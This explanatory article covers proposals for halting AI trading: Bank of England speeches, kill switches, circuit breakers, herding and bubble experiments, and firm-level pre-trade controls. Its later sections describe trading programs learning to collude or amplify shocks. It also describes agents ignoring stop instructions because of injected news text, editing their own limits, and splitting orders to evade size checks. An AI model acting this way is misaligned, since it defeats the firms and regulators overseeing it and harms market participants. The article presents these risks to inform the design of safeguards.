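# Kill switches, circuit breakers and human accountability for autonomous AI trading

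## The proposal to halt AI trading across a market, and the terms it uses

On 30 June 2026 the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, publicly asked whether financial markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty artificial intelligence (AI) models cause a collapse. Computer programs have placed a large share of the orders in shares, currencies and futures for years. These programs, called trading algorithms, decide or carry out orders without a person entering each one. Older ones follow rules that people wrote. The Bank was asking about newer systems, which work out a strategy from data or use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to choose what to buy and sell. These systems can trade faster than a person can supervise, and many might respond to a shock in the same way.

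Trading firms already have off switches, called kill switches, and exchanges have automatic pauses, called circuit breakers. British regulators also hold named managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. It is unclear whether these measures would work for AI, and the Bank is at an early stage of studying the question.

### What Breeden asked at Sintra

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the question at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. Her speech *Agents of change* (2026) covered the use of AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of actions by themselves, in cyber security, trading and payments. Cyber attacks were her most immediate worry. She spent a few paragraphs on trading and mentioned the halt in part of one sentence.

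She began by acknowledging that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought this could change quickly. Earlier in the speech, she had cited measurements showing that the length of software tasks the latest models can complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Because trading differs from writing software, those figures are only weak evidence of how soon firms will hand their trading over to AI, but they explain her urgency.

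Breeden was concerned that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. If a price falls and many agents sell, their selling pushes the price lower, which sets off more selling. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives had drifted from their original goals or from those of public policy. She tied this to what AI researchers call misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. Supervisors have mostly asked whether each firm can use its models well. In her view, they must now also ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together.

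The Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said the same work could explore remedies. She suggested that markets might already be resilient enough, that developers might be able to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals, or that markets might need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would act across the whole market.

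Breeden raised the halt as a question for research and did not propose a rule. She gave no threshold, did not say who would operate the halt, claimed no legal power to impose one and set no date. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reported the same day that trading agents may require new regulation. This fairly summarises Breeden's later remark that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed, but that remark covered payments as well as trading and did not mention a halt.

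The Bank of England had already raised this concern in April 2025, when its *Financial Stability in Focus* described how more advanced AI strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions, so that they act alike in a crisis and make the shock worse. A year later a committee of MPs accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) that Breeden disagreed in a letter and described tests of how agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

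In the speech, Breeden also discussed keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. She judged this unlikely to be realistic for every action an agent takes. She did not argue the point at length, but some arithmetic supports it. If an agent revises its orders ten times a second and a reviewer needs five seconds to judge each revision, fifty reviewers would have to work without a break to keep up with that one agent. Every order would still reach the market five seconds late, when its price may no longer be available.

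Requiring human approval for only some actions is more practical. In October 2026 a global financial watchdog wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, a firm might let small orders through but require approval for any that would double its position. Breeden still wanted a human to be responsible for the model, as now財經 reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, but that is different from having a human approve each trade.

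### How an order reaches the market

When a fund's model outputs a decision to sell 10,000 shares in a company, a second program usually turns it into orders and sets their size, price and timing. Before an order leaves the firm, an automatic software check called a pre-trade control compares it with preset limits, such as a maximum size or a maximum distance from the last traded price, and blocks it if it breaks one.

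Most investors are not members of an exchange, so the order goes next to a broker, which applies its own pre-trade controls. The broker then passes the order to a trading venue, which is an exchange or other organised market. A large trading firm may be a member itself and skip the broker. The venue keeps an order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders sorted by price. If the new order matches one on the other side, the two trade; otherwise, it waits in the book. The whole trip can take less than a thousandth of a second on the fastest connections.

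The fund, the broker and the venue could each stop orders along this route, but they don't all see the same ones. The fund sees its own orders, and the broker sees those of its clients. The venue sees every order on its own book but none on a rival venue's.

The damage from a burst of selling depends on liquidity, which is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. Suppose the best offers to buy in the book are for 3,000 shares at £10.00, 4,000 at £9.99 and 5,000 at £9.97. If the fund sells all 10,000 shares at once, it uses up the first two offers and part of the third. It gets £9.987 a share on average, and the price falls by three pence to £9.97.

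If the second and third offers had belonged to a market maker who withdrew them just before the sale, and the next buyer was waiting at £9.80, the same sale would bring £9.86 on average and move the price by twenty pence.

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference and bears the risk that the price moves against its holdings. That risk grows when prices fall fast, and a market maker may respond by widening the gap between its two prices or leaving the market. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, amplify volatility and collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Market makers rely heavily on trading algorithms, so a halt that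 included their programs would remove the offers to buy that cushion a fall.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

A fixed-rule algorithm follows rules its author wrote. It might sell 500 shares every three minutes until it has sold 10,000, and pause if the price drops 2% below the day's opening. An engineer can read these rules and know roughly how the program will behave in a crash. But errors in the code or settings can still make it trade in ways its author didn't intend, so even the simplest programs need a kill switch.

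A learned model has no such rule to read. Developers feed it past prices, orders and perhaps news, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its forecasts, or its profits in a simulated market, improve. Developers can test the model in conditions they have thought of, but they can't say in advance what it will do in others. Retraining on new data can also change its behaviour even if the code around it stays the same, so it is important to know which version is the production model, the one in live use.

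For the purposes of a halt, an AI trading agent is any trading system whose decisions come from a learned model, often a language model, and which acts without approval of each step. An agent built on a language model takes an objective in ordinary words, reads news and company filings, uses other software to get prices and do calculations, and works through several steps before it places an order. A language model may take seconds where the fastest algorithms take millionths of a second, but the agent can adjust the settings of a faster program or write one.

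Real systems mix these types, which makes "AI trading" hard to define. For example, a fixed-rule program may place orders based on a machine-learning model's forecast, and it isn't obvious whether a halt on AI trading should cover such a system.

The idea of agents acting alike is also ambiguous. Two agents may sell together because both read the same headline, or because one reacted to the other's sale. Only the second is herding in the strict sense, where many traders take the same side because they follow one another. Breeden's speech touched on both. They may need different remedies, since hiding traders' orders from one another might reduce herding but wouldn't affect a shared response to a headline.

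### Whom each safeguard binds

Breeden mentioned circuit breakers and kill switches in the same breath, but they bind different people.

A kill switch cancels the open orders of a single system, firm or client and blocks new ones, while everyone else goes on trading. A firm can use one on itself, a broker on a client, or a trading venue on a member. It suits a fault known to come from one party. It does not undo trades, so a firm that has bought a million shares by mistake still owns them.

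A circuit breaker pauses or limits trading for everyone at a venue when a price moves past a set threshold. The venue can act before anyone knows who caused the move, which is a great advantage when events unfold in seconds. However, pension funds, private investors and programs that are working properly have to stop too.

An accountable person is a named individual who answers to the regulator for a model or an activity and can face sanctions for failures. Naming one does not stop trading orders, but it may help prevent failures by giving someone whose career is at stake a reason to ask beforehand how the firm tested the model and who can switch it off. Britain's senior managers regime already makes executives personally answerable for set parts of a business in this way. Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, said the FCA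 would apply the regime to AI agents and hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, The Star reported in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

The market-wide AI halt that Breeden raised would apply across the market, like a circuit breaker, but respond to a malfunction, like a kill switch, so neither term fits it well. If it stopped all trading, it would differ from existing circuit breakers mainly in its trigger. Stopping only AI trading would require someone to identify, within seconds, which orders came from AI. Breeden left this open. The term "AI kill switch" is also ambiguous. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for one, but the phrase by itself could mean a switch for one model, one firm or a whole market.

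### How far autonomous trading has gone

Not very far, on the evidence of autumn 2026. The main source is a survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version with its detailed questions about agents. Of those 105 firms:

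- 80% used agents to support decisions that people make
- 46% had agents that can execute actions within predefined rules
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time

The groups overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The most common agents helped with coding and office productivity. At most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades.

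These figures cover financial firms generally, including banks and insurers, so they don't measure the share of trading that AI agents carry out. They also count firms rather than money, so the percentage would be the same whether one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents was a large trader or an insurer automating its paperwork. The figures are self-reported, and because the detailed questions were about agents, they may miss learned models that forecast prices inside older trading programs.

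JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story of 13 November. They are among the largest banks and hedge funds, so their caution is probably better evidence about the market than the survey's percentages. However, any of them could change its policy without notice.

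The survey's findings on shared suppliers are more concerning. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. 凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. One faulty update could therefore reach many firms at once, and some of them would struggle to diagnose it, though these figures don't show that trading models behave alike.

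The Bank of England returned to the subject on 26 November in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which carries the views of its Financial Policy Committee, the body that watches for risks to the whole financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee judged that firms still made limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions, those whose failure would hurt the wider system. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence. It also found that accountability, liability and compensation remain unsettled when an automated transaction turns out badly.

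In June, Breeden spoke of a halt for the case where faulty models cause a meltdown. The committee thought that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even when each agent is working as intended. A halt triggered only by evidence of a broken model would not take effect in that case.

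## What a halt would have to stop

AI trading could damage a market in at least four ways, and a halt that stops one may do nothing about another or make it worse. A single model may malfunction and flood a venue with orders. Many properly working models may sell on the same signal. Models may learn to manipulate prices, or to compete less hard than they could. AI market makers may all withdraw at once. The flood of orders is the only malfunction in the ordinary sense, and the only problem that switching off one firm reliably solves.

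### One model floods a venue

Suppose a program is meant to send a few hundred orders in a morning, but a wrong setting makes it send 1,000 every second. If each order buys 100 shares at £10, the firm spends £1 million a second. If a supervisor takes two minutes to notice the fault and find the switch, the firm will have bought £120 million of unwanted shares.

The venue would see one member's orders jump far above their usual number, often repeating the same size and direction, while everyone else traded normally or took the other side. The surge develops within seconds and continues until someone intervenes. The American broker Knight Capital needed about 45 minutes to stop its faulty software in 2012. Stopping the firm ends the surge, and any traders who reacted to the false prices then have little reason to continue.

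A learned model can also fail without a flood of orders. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter's business school, Jonathan Hall (2024) described an experiment in which researchers altered the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice. An image-recognition network then labelled the panda a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices, accidental or deliberate, could likewise flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell".

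The orders that followed might be of normal size and within every limit, so the venue would notice nothing odd. The firm's own staff would also struggle to tell an error from a real pattern that only the model had detected. Hall concluded that such programs need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch.

If several firms rent the same faulty model from one supplier, switching it off at one firm leaves it running at the others. To stop it everywhere, someone would have to know which firms use it.

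### Many sound models sell on the same signal

In this case every program does what its owner wants. A headline suggests that a bank is in trouble, a hundred funds' models respond to it the same way, and each fund sells a modest amount. The venue sees a falling price and a long list of sellers, none of which has broken a limit. If the largest seller is responsible for 3% of the selling, stopping that fund leaves the other 97%.

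How fast this develops depends on who is selling. Programs that react to prices can turn a fall into a rout within seconds. Agents that read the news may take seconds or minutes, and funds with large holdings may sell over days. A pause for the whole market gives buyers time to arrive, but it doesn't change the news, and the models may still sell when trading resumes.

Hall expected AI to make such episodes more likely. He imagined a program called Val, which estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs. If Val outperforms human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave the market. Firms then converge on the best way to build such a program, and nobody has a financial reason to back a different one. Prices become more accurate in normal times, but the market loses the variety of opinion that supplies buyers when prices fall.

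Crowding also leads funds to borrow more to keep their returns up, because each trade earns less when too much money goes into the same trades. If a trade's return falls from 4% a year to 1%, a fund must hold four times as many assets to make the same profit, ignoring the cost of the loan. A 5% fall in their price then costs the fund 20% of its capital. Hall, who started as a trader in the 1990s, compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders. Its rivals hired mathematicians to pursue similar trades. After the Asian and Russian financial crises of 1997 and 1998, the fund almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

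Hall called his view an intuition and offered no measurements for it. He allowed that programs with different training data and time horizons might be as varied as people, and he thought AI could make markets more diverse at first and less so later. He also pointed out that firms with similar loss limits can sell at the same time, which could happen even if their models disagreed.

### Experiments on herding and bubbles

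One experiment gives some reason to worry less about herding. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's 2009 laboratory study of 32 financial professionals.

Participants in this experiment trade an asset whose true value they don't know. Each gets a private signal, a colour that indicates whether a high or a low value is more likely, and can also consider how others have traded. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if it rests on the private signal. Economists call it an information cascade when a participant disregards the signal because of others' trades. Herding is a cascade in which the participant follows the crowd.

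Hansen and Lee gave the task to four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The instructions mirrored those given to the professionals. On average, the models made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the settings, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models disregarded their signals, they traded against the trend. In a falling market they would therefore buy, which would slow the fall.

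This was not always the most profitable approach, because other people's trades can reveal what they know and the models gave that too little weight. Hansen and Lee therefore tried a version with extra guidance on making profitable decisions, to approximate roughly the tuning a financial firm would do. The models then joined cascades when that was profitable. According to the paper's abstract, the guidance induced them to herd, but according to its introduction they were still reluctant, so the effect was probably partial. The result still matters because a trading firm is likely to tell its agents to maximise profit.

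The models' good results also depended on the colours of the signals. The original experiment used neutral colours. In another variation, green stood for a probable high value and red for a probable low one, and the models did about as well as before. When Hansen and Lee swapped the two colours, the models made very few rational decisions. The models had apparently absorbed the usual associations of red and green from human writing. Models that learned from similar text might share this weakness, so unusual data could mislead many of them at once, though the experiment did not test this.

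The human sample was small, and the language models date from 2024 and early 2025. Hansen and Lee also stress that they were not trying to model a realistic market.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) studied bubbles instead. It tested 15 models from five developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found a wider range of outcomes than several earlier experiments, which had suggested that language models would calm markets.

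Each market had six agents and ran for 50 periods. In every period the agents forecast the next price, and a formula set the current price by adding a dividend of 3 to the average forecast and dividing the sum by 1.05 to allow for 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 ÷ 1.05, or 60, which is the asset's fundamental value (the price its dividends justify). If everyone forecasts 120, the price is about 117. High forecasts therefore largely come true, with a slight pull back towards 60. A rise in price counted as a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

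When all six agents ran the same model, the outcome depended on the model. Frontier models settled on the fundamental value. Some weaker models avoided bubbles but did not forecast as the standard economic theory of rational behaviour predicts. Others produced bubbles much like those of human participants.

Markets whose agents ran a mix of models were harder to predict. The same set-up could stay calm in one run and bubble repeatedly in the next, without any outside shock. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of agents ran models prone to them.

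Advanced models also stopped forecasting the fundamental value when they were mixed with simpler ones, and began to follow the trend if other agents did so. This was partly because an agent earned points for accurate forecasts and nothing if it missed by more than 7, so one that kept forecasting 60 while the price stood at 120 would earn nothing. Following the trend could earn an advanced model more at the expense of simpler ones, but it could also make prices more volatile.

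A firm could therefore test its model alone, find it steady and still see it join a bubble in a live market. However, the agents in the study only made forecasts and never placed orders. The study's periods don't correspond to real time, so it can't show how fast such a bubble would grow or burst.

### Why agents that don't herd can still sell together

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each participant has a private signal. Agents at different firms may have no comparable private information if they run the same model on the same news.

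Suppose an asset is sound, and each of ten agents has a 30% chance of misreading the evidence and selling. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten sell is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If they share a model and a news feed, and so always make the same error, the chance is 30%. No agent has followed another, and each has relied entirely on its own information, which Hansen and Lee would count as rational.

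The agents don't have to be identical for this to matter. Suppose 100 funds each buy or sell £10 million of shares in a day, and either choice is equally likely. If they decide independently, their trades mostly cancel out, and the typical imbalance (the standard deviation) is £100 million. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the typical imbalance is £554 million. For N funds of equal size with correlation ρ, the typical imbalance as a share of the total traded is the square root of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

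Adding more firms would barely reduce the imbalance if their decisions were correlated. With 10,000 funds dividing the same £1 billion, the imbalance would drop to £10 million if they decided independently, but only to £548 million if their decisions had a correlation of 0.3. A regulator who counts the firms in a market could therefore badly overestimate how varied their trading is.

Nobody knows the correlation for real agents. Hansen and Lee found, as other researchers had, that language models' answers vary less than people's, which suggests a higher correlation. But they deliberately left the effects of shared models out of their study.

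Mixing models does not fully solve the problem either. Some of the mixed markets that Saxena and colleagues ran were less stable than markets where every agent used the same frontier model. The shared model's answer was correct in those markets, though, and sharing a model is most dangerous when its output is wrong or leads every agent to sell at once.

### Models that learn to collude or manipulate

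Hall's other imaginary program, Flo, makes little use of what an asset is worth and profits by predicting what other traders will do. Hall feared that programs like Flo would learn to collude, because traders who meet repeatedly often earn more by cooperating than by competing.

He drew on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), in which Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let trading programs learn in a simulated market. The programs used reinforcement learning: they tried trades, recorded what each one earned and came to favour those that had earned the most. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they exchanged no messages. In some versions of the market, their profits still came close to those of a full cartel.

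Suppose, for example, that two programs correctly value a share at £10.12 when its price is £10.00. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by a penny, and both pay the final price.

- If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to £10.08 and each makes £160. This is the competitive result, because neither could earn more by changing its own order.
- If each buys only 3,000, the price rises to £10.06 and each makes £180.
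- If one buys 4,000 and the other 3,000, the price rises to £10.07. The larger buyer makes £200 and the smaller one £150.

Both programs earn more if both hold back, but each could gain £20 by buying more while the other holds back. When little else moves the price, the other program can tell from a price of £10.07 that its rival bought more. If it then buys 4,000 shares in each of the next few rounds, the first program can make at most £160 a round, £20 less than when both held back. After two such rounds, the first program has lost more than it gained.

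The programs can learn this by trial and error. Large orders bring one good round and several poor ones, while small orders bring a steady £180. Each program ends up holding back as long as the last price shows that the other did the same, and buying heavily otherwise. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and it requires a memory of recent prices but no agreement between the programs.

If unrelated orders randomly push the price up or down by ten pence, nothing can be learned from a one-penny difference. Programs can still earn more than competitors should, by learning to be too cautious. Profits on large orders vary more, so large orders are more likely to have a run of losses by chance. After such a run, a program lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If all the programs learn this way,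 they all trade too little, and the price stays further from the asset's real value.

An observer might see nothing alarming, only steady profits, prices that are slow to reflect news and somewhat less liquidity. Hall reported that the simulated collusion reduced liquidity and the information in prices. Programs take many rounds to learn such behaviour, possibly before they trade live, and it could then last for months. There is no sudden move to trigger a halt, and programs that come back unchanged will resume the same strategies. Removing one firm might break up a pair, but its replacement could learn the same behaviour. Retraining the programs is more likely to work than pausing them.

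Manipulation could happen much faster. Flo might discover that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so learn to make shocks worse. Hall warned that this tendency could stay hidden until a shock hits. Switching off that one program would then help, if anyone could identify it in time. He suggested building regulators' rule books into training, and testing whether a program values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught".

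It is unclear how far the collusion results carry over to real markets, which have more participants and change while a program is learning. Hall cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that firms trading their own money mostly used simple statistical methods rather than neural networks, though most thought reinforcement learning was promising.

### AI market makers withdraw together

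Market makers can cause a crash by cancelling their offers to buy, even if they sell nothing themselves. Suppose five of them each offer to buy 2,000 shares close to the current price, so that a sale of 10,000 would barely move it. Their models all forecast more volatility and cancel most of these offers. An ordinary sale of 6,000 shares now pushes the price down sharply, which seems to confirm the forecast, and the models cancel the rest.

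The warning signs appear in the order book, where offers to buy disappear and the gap between buying and selling prices widens, perhaps before the price has moved much. Cancelling an order can take less than a thousandth of a second, so the whole sequence may be over before anyone looks at a screen. In the 2010 Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

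Stopping one firm makes this worse. A kill switch on one of the five market makers cancels its offers to buy along with its offers to sell. The other four then face more of the selling, and their models may withdraw their offers too. A pause for everyone prevents sales at very low prices while offers are missing, but it can't force market makers to come back.

In 2024, Hall worried that the destabilising behaviour of high-frequency market makers might spread to algorithms with much larger positions. He returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a talk listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*, which he gave at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026. Jakubowski reported Hall's warning about the supply of liquidity the next day.

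The experiments provide little evidence about this danger. In the market that Saxena and colleagues built, a formula produces a price in every period whatever the agents do, so liquidity can't dry up.

### Telling the failures apart

A venue that has to choose a response will probably see only a falling price at first. Suppose a share drops 4% in ten seconds. The venue's records could point to different causes:

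- One member made 85% of the sales and sent fifty times its usual number of orders. Its program is probably faulty, and a kill switch on that member should work.
- Two hundred members sold, and the largest accounted for 4% of the total. Many traders are responding to the same signal or to each other, and only a measure that covers all of them would have much effect.
- Few shares changed hands, but 90% of the offers to buy disappeared before the price fell. Market makers have left, and a kill switch on any that are still there would deepen the problem.

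Real cases will often be less clear. A faulty program's selling can drive market makers away, which makes the next sale more damaging. The original fault may have ended by the time the price reaches its lowest point. Slow collusion would not show up in a ten-second record.

AI may make the diagnosis harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argued that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. Prices would then be harder to interpret. He recommended separating parts of the market so that a human fallback survives. His argument is theoretical, but it is relevant to any halt that depends on officials recognising a malfunction within seconds.

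### What nobody has measured in live markets

No published study has measured how closely AI agents' orders match when different firms run the same model. No one has shown whether learned collusion survives in a real market, or whether AI market makers leave sooner than older programs do. The experiments show what can happen in small, artificial markets, but not how likely it is on an exchange.

One reason is that there is still little to measure. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). He mentioned herding and closer links between important areas,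 such as trading in gilts (British government bonds), as possible risks. He said that if the Bank found something worrying, it would tend to speak first to the firms concerned and then to regulators. That could work for a slow build-up of similar positions, but it would be far too slow for a crash that lasts minutes.

Measurement will be difficult even when more agents are trading. Hansen and Lee note that market data make it hard to distinguish deliberate herding from cases where many traders have the same information. Researchers would also need to know which model produced each order, but a venue may know only which member sent it. The Bank's Project Logos studies AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, where researchers can see what each agent does but must decide how the rest of the market behaves.

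## Kill switches inside trading firms, brokers and exchanges

The firm that runs a trading algorithm is usually best placed to stop it, because it knows what the program is supposed to do. But by the time someone presses the kill switch, the program may have bought far more than the firm can afford. A good design therefore begins with limits that block individual bad orders. It also needs a plan for handling any unwanted position the program has built up and a rule about who may restart the program.

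### Limits on every order

Suppose a fund's agent trades a share priced at about £10. It usually sends orders for 500 shares, or £5,000, and rarely holds more than £300,000 of them. The fund might set these pre-trade controls:

- Price: no order more than 3% away from the last traded price
- Size: no order above £25,000
- Message rate: no more than 100 new, changed or cancelled orders a second
- Position: no more than £500,000, including orders that have not traded yet

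The limits work together. The faulty program described earlier sent 1,000 orders a second for 100 shares each. Each order was worth £1,000, so all of them would pass the size limit. The message limit would slow the buying to £100,000 a second, and the position limit would stop it after five seconds, when the position reached £500,000.

The position limit only works this well if it counts open orders. Reports of completed trades take time to come back, and a program could send millions of pounds of orders before the first report arrived. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the main EU rule on controlling trading algorithms, requires firms to count each order against their limits immediately.

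A trading program often splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, warns firms against checking only the child orders. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says firms should also limit the parent order and compare the running total of child orders with it, in case the splitting program gets stuck in a loop.

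ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and let the order through if the trader insists. It expects firms to have hard blocks and strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds. EU law allows a firm to override a hard block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management team has checked the trade and a designated person has authorised it.

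### Signals that trip the switch

A pre-trade control blocks an order but may leave the program running. To decide when to stop the program itself, a firm can watch its losses, its order rate and any mismatch between its expected and actual positions.

Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its peak, as a percentage of that peak. If an account reached £10 million and is now worth £9.6 million, its drawdown is 4%. This signal can pick up any failure that loses money, including poor decisions by a learned model, but it can do so slowly. A faulty program that keeps buying pushes the price up, so its holdings may show a profit until it stops buying.

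The threshold is also hard to choose. An account that follows a random walk with no trend and has an annual volatility of 10% has a 99% chance of falling at least 5% from a peak within a year, a 63% chance of falling at least 10% and a 9% chance of falling at least 20%. A switch set at 5% would almost certainly stop a sound program within the year. One set at 20% would rarely do so, but it would let a faulty program lose a fifth of the money before stopping it.

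The order rate gives a much faster warning of a flood of orders, but it doesn't help when a model sends bad orders at a normal rate.

To check for a mismatch, the firm compares the position its parent orders call for with the trades its venues report. If the agent asked for 10,000 shares and the venues report 15,000, something has gone wrong, regardless of how the price has moved. This check can catch a runaway program within a second or so. It can't catch a mistaken instruction, because if someone asks for 10 million shares instead of 10,000, the intended and actual positions will still match.

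EU law requires monitoring systems to alert staff within five seconds of an event, but a person must then read the alert and act. Without other limits, a program spending £1 million a second could spend up to £5 million before the alert appeared. It makes sense to let a clear signal, such as a large mismatch, trip the kill switch automatically and to leave ambiguous signals to staff.

Firms must also decide what happens when a signal is missing. In most programming languages, a comparison with an invalid number comes out as false, so a test for "loss greater than 5%" will never trip the switch if the price feed returns an invalid number. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent whose strict check on incoming data caught an invalid previous closing price from its price feed. It is safer to block new orders until valid data return.

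### Cancelling the open orders

The switch should block new orders before it cancels the old ones, or the program may replace each order as it is cancelled. It should also cancel parent orders, which would otherwise generate more child orders. Then it has to wait for each venue to confirm the cancellations. Some orders will trade before their cancellations arrive, so the firm must then recalculate its position.

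Cancelling all of a firm's orders may do unnecessary harm, especially if some of its programs are working properly and supplying liquidity. To cancel only one program's orders, the firm must know which program sent each order. EU law requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order. *Emergency Controls*, the help page for the kill function in CQG's trading software, describes how users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. Users must then confirm the cancellation, which guards against cancelling the wrong orders but takes a few seconds.

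ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button, as long as a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. A firm would probably fail this test if its head of trading had to telephone five desks and each desk decided for itself whether to withdraw its orders.

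### What to do with the remaining position

If the switch works but the firm is left with a million unwanted shares worth £10 million, it can sell, hold or hedge them.

Selling £10 million of shares at once might push the price down enough to cost the firm 3%, or £300,000. Holding them costs nothing immediately, but if the share price typically moves 2% in a day, the firm stands to gain or lose about £200,000 by the next day. It could hedge by selling £10 million of index futures, which are contracts whose price follows the whole market. The firm would gain on these if the market fell. If market-wide moves explain half the variance in the share's price, the hedge would reduce the typical daily gain or loss to about £141,000. The firm could then sell the shares gradually.

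The best choice between holding, hedging and selling the positions a stopped algorithm leaves behind depends on how easily the shares trade and how large a loss the firm can survive. If many firms are selling, an immediate sale will cost more and make the fall worse. EU law requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. I would want the firm to write these arrangements down in advance. For example, it might hold any position below £1 million, hedge anything larger, and let only a person start a sale.

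The switch must still allow trades that reduce the position. Zhang exempted orders to close options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell shares at a set price) from the agent's limits on order value, because a control that prevents the owner from closing a position is a hazard. This exemption depends on accurate records. If the firm's system shows a million shares that the firm doesn't own, an order to "close" the position will open a new one.

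Positions with two parts need particular care. In one incident Zhang recorded, the agent sold the shares in a position, but missing software prevented it from closing the related options for two and a half hours.

### Keeping the program off until a person clears it

A program that restarts by itself may repeat the fault. EU law requires a limit on how many times a strategy can execute. When the strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The system should also stay off after a reboot, since people often try restarting the computer first.

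Before clearing the program, that person should know what caused the fault and exactly which version will run, and should have checked the firm's position against the venues' records. A learned model that failed on a particular pattern of prices will probably fail on it again, so restarting the same model is reasonable only if the cause lay elsewhere, such as in a data feed. Going back to an earlier version can also be dangerous, as it was for Knight Capital. Lower limits for the first hours would reduce losses if the diagnosis is wrong.

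### Why the switch sits outside the model

If the kill switch is part of the model, a fault in the model can also disable the switch. A program stuck in a loop may never reach the code that stops it. A language model may misread an instruction to stop, or text in a news story may cause it to ignore one. An agent that can write code might also change its own limits to increase its profits, even without any intention of escaping control.

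The usual remedy is to send every order through a separate program that alone holds the passwords for the broker or venue, so the model can request trades but can't place them itself. The program should get prices and trade reports directly from outside sources, and the model should not have permission to change the program's settings.

The agent in Zhang's study could propose changes to the rules of its own trading strategies, but ordinary code prevented it from changing who had to approve a trade or whether a strategy was active. For instance, it could tighten the price at which a strategy sold, but couldn't give itself permission to trade without approval.

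A separate program can still have gaps. ESMA warns that traders may evade a size limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, and a learned model could learn to do the same if it earned more that way. Limits on the total position are harder to evade.

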